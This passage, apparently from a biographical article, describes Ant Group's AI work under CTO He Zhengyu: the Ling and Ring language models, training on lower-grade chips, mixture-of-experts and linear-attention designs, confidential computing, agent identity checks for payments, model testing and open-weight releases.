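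Intel announced in 2022 that it was dropping SGX from personal-computer processors, and cloud companies came to prefer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine. Michaud and colleagues consider these less secure, because customers must trust an entire guest operating system, but programs can run in them unchanged. Ant uses them too, including for its language models, as Intel's *Ant Group Develops Confidential Computing for SaaS* describes. In July 2026 the CNCF promoted Confidential Containers, which applies this approach to Kubernetes, to its incubation stage (CNCF 2026). That project grew out of Kata Containers, so Ant's work on Kata is now closer to common practice than the enclave software it developed with Tsinghua.

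## Large models and AI security under He as CTO

By late 2025, He Zhengyu's work as CTO centred on language models. The Straits Times, which dates his appointment to 2023, reported that he was leading his team to "focus 200 per cent on AI". He told the newspaper that Ant had studied foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, before ChatGPT was well known. Ant used them internally, but he admitted that it had underestimated how important they would become.

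### Who is responsible for what

Ant divides its AI and security work among several managers. zhangxinyue named He as leader of the Ling team in October 2025, but by September 2026 Xiting headed the models. Luo Ji was president of the Platform Technology Business Group in November 2025. Wei Tao is chief technology security officer and chairs Ant's cryptographic computing company, which works on ways to process data without exposing it. Chen Liang is a vice president and CTO of Ant's security division, so "Ant's security CTO" in the Chinese press refers to Chen, not He.

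It is unclear which of these managers report to He. His title connects him with Ant's general technical direction, but Chen explained the company's 2026 products for controlling AI agents.

### Training on lower-grade chips

In March 2025 the Ling team published *Every FLOP Counts*, with He as the last named author. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and training a large model takes a very large number of them. The team had trained two models, Ling-Lite with 16.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and Ling-Plus with 290 billion. zhangxinyue's figure of 1.68 billion for Ling-Lite has a misplaced decimal point.

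The fastest chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H800, were scarce, and companies also needed them to serve customers at busy times. The team therefore used five types of chip, which it identified only by letter. The last column below shows price divided by speed.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Price per hour (yuan) | Supports 8-bit training | Hourly price per 100 trillion operations a second (yuan) |
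|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | No | 1.89 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | No | 3.75 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | No | 3.21 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | Yes | 2.78 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | Yes | 3.84 |

The team estimated that training Ling-Plus on a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) would cost 6.35 million yuan on chip D and 5.08 million on lower-grade hardware, a saving of 20%. Only chip A costs less than D for the same peak speed, so either A handled much of the training in the cheaper set-up, or the slower chips ran closer to their peak speed than D did.

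Mixing chips caused two main problems, the first of which was accuracy. Different chips give slightly different results for the same calculation, and these small errors add up over a long training run. The team wrote software to make the chips behave alike and a monitoring tool, XPUTimer, to trace faults. XPUTimer records only selected events, about 1.5 megabytes per chip at each training step, roughly 90% less than full monitoring.

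The second problem was waiting. In ordinary distributed training, groups of chips called workers process different pieces of text and combine their results after every step, so the fastest worker waits for the slowest. The Ling team used a method named EDiT, which lets each worker train alone for a set time. If all workers start from the parameters θ and worker i arrives at θᵢ, its change is

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

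In simplified form, the new shared parameters are

θ′ = θ − Σ wᵢΔᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight that worker i receives. A fast worker completes more steps in the time available. EDiT leaves out workers whose changes look abnormal, adjusts the weights to reduce the influence of noisy ones and limits very large changes. It also exchanges parameters one layer at a time, while the chips continue calculating.

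The team reported a gain of up to 66.1% from EDiT, but described it once as a reduction in training time and once as a speed-up. These are different, because a 66.1% increase in speed reduces training time by only about 40%.

Ant trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens. At the estimated rates, this would have cost about 57 million yuan on chip D and 46 million on the cheaper hardware. The 11 million difference is tiny compared with the 35.03 billion yuan Ant spent on technology in 2025, although the estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and later training. Ant probably benefited more from being able to use whatever chips it could get than from the saving. The columnist 象先志 (2026), in *何小鹏,蚂蚁的"AI理想型"*, similarly read the paper as a challenge to the assumption that large models require Nvidia's best chips.

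### Ling-1T

Ant released Ling-1T on 9 October 2025. Like the first Ling models, it is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain a set of small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the layer's input, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the result from expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it, and the sum includes only the chosen experts. Ling-1T has a trillion parameters but uses 51 billion for each token, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 series. It therefore does about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a model that uses all its parameters every time. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and the computer has to keep all of them ready.

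Ant trained Ling-1T with FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the more common 16. This halves the memory for each number, but 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so rounding is coarser. Developers usually compensate by scaling groups of numbers to fit the format's range and keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Training became more than 15% faster, according to zhangxinyue, and the loss of accuracy was 0.1%, according to 象先志.

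FP8 also restricts the choice of hardware. Of the five chips in the March paper, only D and E supported it. Ling-1T may not have needed the fastest chips, since E was one of the slowest. But the March paper's results on cheap hardware do not necessarily apply to Ling-1T, which is a much larger model.

Ant most widely publicised its result on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Ling-1T scored 70.42% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.10%, a gap of about a tenth of one question on the 30-question test. The difference in response length is more meaningful. Ling-1T used just over 4,000 tokens on average and Gemini more than 5,000, though Ling-1T is not a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Ant's reasoning series, Ring, starts from the same base models. Ant had released a preview of the series' trillion-parameter version,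 Ring-1T, on 30 September.

### Releases in 2026

Ant released more trillion-parameter models in the first half of 2026. In February it released Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T, and it called the latter the first reasoning model with a "hybrid linear" architecture. In Ant's own tests, Ring-2.5-1T scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. traeai's *蚂蚁百灵双响开源* (2026) dates the open release of Ling-2.6-1T and a smaller model, Ling-2.6-flash, to 30 April. Ring-2.6-1T followed in May.

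The hybrid design reduces the computation needed to process long texts. A model uses attention to draw on earlier text. In ordinary attention, it compares each new token with all the previous ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a summary of fixed size. For texts of more than 32,000 tokens, Ring-2.5-1T generated output over three times as fast as its predecessor, according to TMTPost's *Ant Group Open-sources World's First Hybrid Linear Architecture Model Ring-2.5-1T* (2026).

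Ling-3.0-flash, released on 24 July, uses a newer version called Kimi Delta Attention. It updates its summary S at each token t by the rule

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The key k marks what a piece of information is about, and v is the information's content. The values in α set how much of each part of the old summary the model keeps, and β sets how strongly it writes the new content. I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave the summary unchanged. The first term partly erases what the summary held under the key, and the second adds the new content. If a document gives an account balance as 500 yuan and later corrects it to 300, the model can replace the first figure. A fixed-size summary still loses detail, so one layer in every six uses a fuller form of attention.

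With Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group also moved towards smaller models. The model has 124 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. Ant Group (2026) presented it as the part of an AI agent that carries out a task after a larger model has planned the steps, and trained it in more than 10,000 interactive environments. 王 (2026) reported in *黄仁勋力挺开源同一天，蚂蚁百灵扔出124B“执行模型”* that it beat Ring-2.6-1T on 11 of 12 tests.

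Ant proposed two measures for such models: the average test score divided by total parameters, and the same score divided by active parameters. Ling-3.0-flash came first on both, but the measures strongly favour small models. A model ten times as large would need ten times the score to match it, which is impossible if the smaller model scores above 10%.

Ant has since released larger and more specialised versions:

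| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Lite | March 2025 | 16.8 | 2.75 | 16% |
| Ling-Plus | March 2025 | 290 | 28.8 | 10% |
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1,000 | 51 | 5% |
| Ling-3.0-flash | July 2026 | 124 | 5.1 | 4% |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | August 2026 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Ling-3.1-flash | September 2026 | 560 | 25 | 4% |
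| Ling-3.2-flash | November 2026 | 560 | 25 | 4% |
| Ling-3.2-air | November 2026 | 124 | 5.5 | 4% |

Ling 3.0 has specialised versions for finance, health care and images. Ant already had a separate series, Ming, for several kinds of media, but Ling-3.2-flash and Ling-3.2-air also accept text, images and video. *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Ling-3.2-flash beat Anthropic's Opus 5 on three visual tests.

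Ling-3.2-air, released on 24 November, is the newest Ling model. It scored 58.28 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, up from 26.40 for its predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, according to IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026). The gain is large mainly because that predecessor is the image version. The text-only Ling-3.0-flash had already scored 56.6 in July. If the test conditions were similar, Ant restored a coding ability that the image version lacked and improved on it slightly.

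### Protecting models and controlling agents

A company that runs a language model on someone else's computer needs to prevent the operator from copying the model's parameters and keep users' questions private. In 2024 Ant introduced SecretFlow Cloud, a service that hosts models and runs them in encrypted form.

A trusted execution environment can keep both the model and the user's data secret. After remote attestation, the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the model, and the user sends an encrypted question. The machine also encrypts its answer.

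Encryption cannot stop a model from making a bad decision, and bad decisions matter more when the model can spend money. Ant had processed 300 million payments involving AI by the autumn of 2026, according to Zhang. Leiphone's *大模型牌桌上，蚂蚁如何出牌？* gives the example of a user who asks Alipay's assistant to buy a coffee every morning at ten. The assistant has to find a shop, place the order and pay, perhaps while the user is asleep.

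At a conference in Shanghai on 10 September 2026, Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, set out what such a purchase requires (快科技, *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：做智能体商业爆发的“催化剂”*, 2026). The user has to define what the agent may do. The payment system has to identify which agent is acting, much as a bank has to identify its customer. The user's agent should be able to judge whether the shop's agent can fulfil the order. Fraud controls protect the money, and a record of each step helps settle disputes. If the wrong drink arrives, the record should show whether the user gave a bad instruction, the agent misinterpreted it, the message changed on the way or the shop made a mistake.

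The next day Ant launched APASS, a service that registers agents and checks their identity and behaviour. In 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026), Chen explained that the checks behind it link an agent to a particular user and keep comparing its actions with what that user wanted and allowed. When several agents work together, another protocol, ASL, passes this information from one agent to the next. Chen said the older checks are not enough because users give agents broader permission than they give for an ordinary automatic payment.

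More than a million agents had connected to APASS, but only 110,000 were active. Demand was also uncertain. Han said agent commerce had reached its "ChatGPT moment", but when the moderator asked whether Ant's data showed this, he said it did not yet, 雷峰网 reported.

In July, Chen described operating systems for agents on smart glasses, earphones and company servers, with security built in, according to IT之家's *蚂蚁集团副总裁陈亮：智能体越强，信任风险越不容忽视* (2026). The idea resembles Trusted Native, but that doesn't establish that He designed the new systems.

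### Testing the models

Li Zhenhua, the head of Ant's research institute, argued in July 2026 that developers should align models with human values in three stages, starting with general principles, then common rules, then rules for particular uses. Li also said developers should test models for safety, professional competence and concern for people (财新网, *蚂蚁集团研究院院长李振华：让AI模型对齐人类价值伦理*, 2026).

Ant has published one detailed test for a particular use, FinFIRST, which evaluates agents that research financial questions. Investment bankers at China International Capital Corporation helped write its 123 tasks, which are worth an average of 100 points each. Markers grade the whole research process, including whether a reader can trace each figure to its source, so a model can lose points even if its final answer is right. Ant Group (2026) released the test on 10 September with its finance model,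 Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, and described the model's results as "competitive".

Other results suggest caution about giving the models financial work. 王 reported that Ling-3.0-flash completed 28% of the tasks in a simulated bank, second only to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models compared. The low scores show that such work was still hard for these models in July 2026.

These tests measure whether a model does legitimate work correctly, not whether it refuses harmful requests or resists manipulation. *Every Activation Boosted* lists alignment among the areas in which Ant tested Ling 2.0, but developers often use that word for how well answers suit users, which is different from safety.

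### He's statements and the question of open weights

He Zhengyu's best-known statements on AI date from the autumn of 2025. In October, the month of Ling-1T's release, he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "public good". AGI is a still hypothetical AI that could learn and reason across subjects as people do. In the Singapore speech reported on 10 November, he compared workers who avoid AI with people who refused to use Google in its early days. Those people did not defeat the search engine, he said, and had to catch up later. The comparison was advice to individuals and doesn't address whether employers will need fewer workers. No remarks by He from 2026 on trustworthy models or agents have been found.

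Ant shares its models mainly by publishing their weights, the trained parameters, so that others can download and run them. According to 象先志, it had released 18 Ling models by early 2026, all of them open. It has sometimes released the weights a few weeks after the model. Ling-3.1-flash appeared on 30 September and its weights on 15 October. Ant did not mention weights in its launch announcement for Ling-3.2-flash.

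In August Ant also published base versions of two Ling 3.0 models, which have not gone through the final training that shapes how a model responds to users. It included copies saved at earlier stages of training, for a total of six sets of weights. Researchers can use the smaller model to study how models behave or to test a training method with less compute before applying it to the larger one, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026).

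According to his World Economic Forum profile, He strongly believes that security and reliability must be at the core of financial infrastructure. Open weights support this because a bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there. Ant Group recommended running its finance model privately in this way. Ant also reduced the hardware needed. According to 杨 (2026), in *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash*, storing most of Ling-3.1-flash's experts in a 4-bit format cut the weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes, so four graphics processors could do the work of eight.

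Openness also fits He's 2019 warning about "Galápagos syndrome" and the HyperEnclave paper's objection to closed hardware.

Critics of open weights worry about what other people may do with a powerful model. 王 discussed the release of Ling-3.0-flash in the context of a dispute in the United States that week. Twenty-five companies had signed a letter asking governments to regulate open models cautiously, while more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development. 王 asked whether open models could be both safe and powerful and presented Ling-3.0-flash as Ant's answer. But the evidence offered was a list of performance scores, which supports the claim that the model is powerful but not that it is safe. Open weights are consistent with the kind of security He Zhengyu has usually discussed, which is the protection of data and systems, but his known statements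 do not address misuse by people who download the models.
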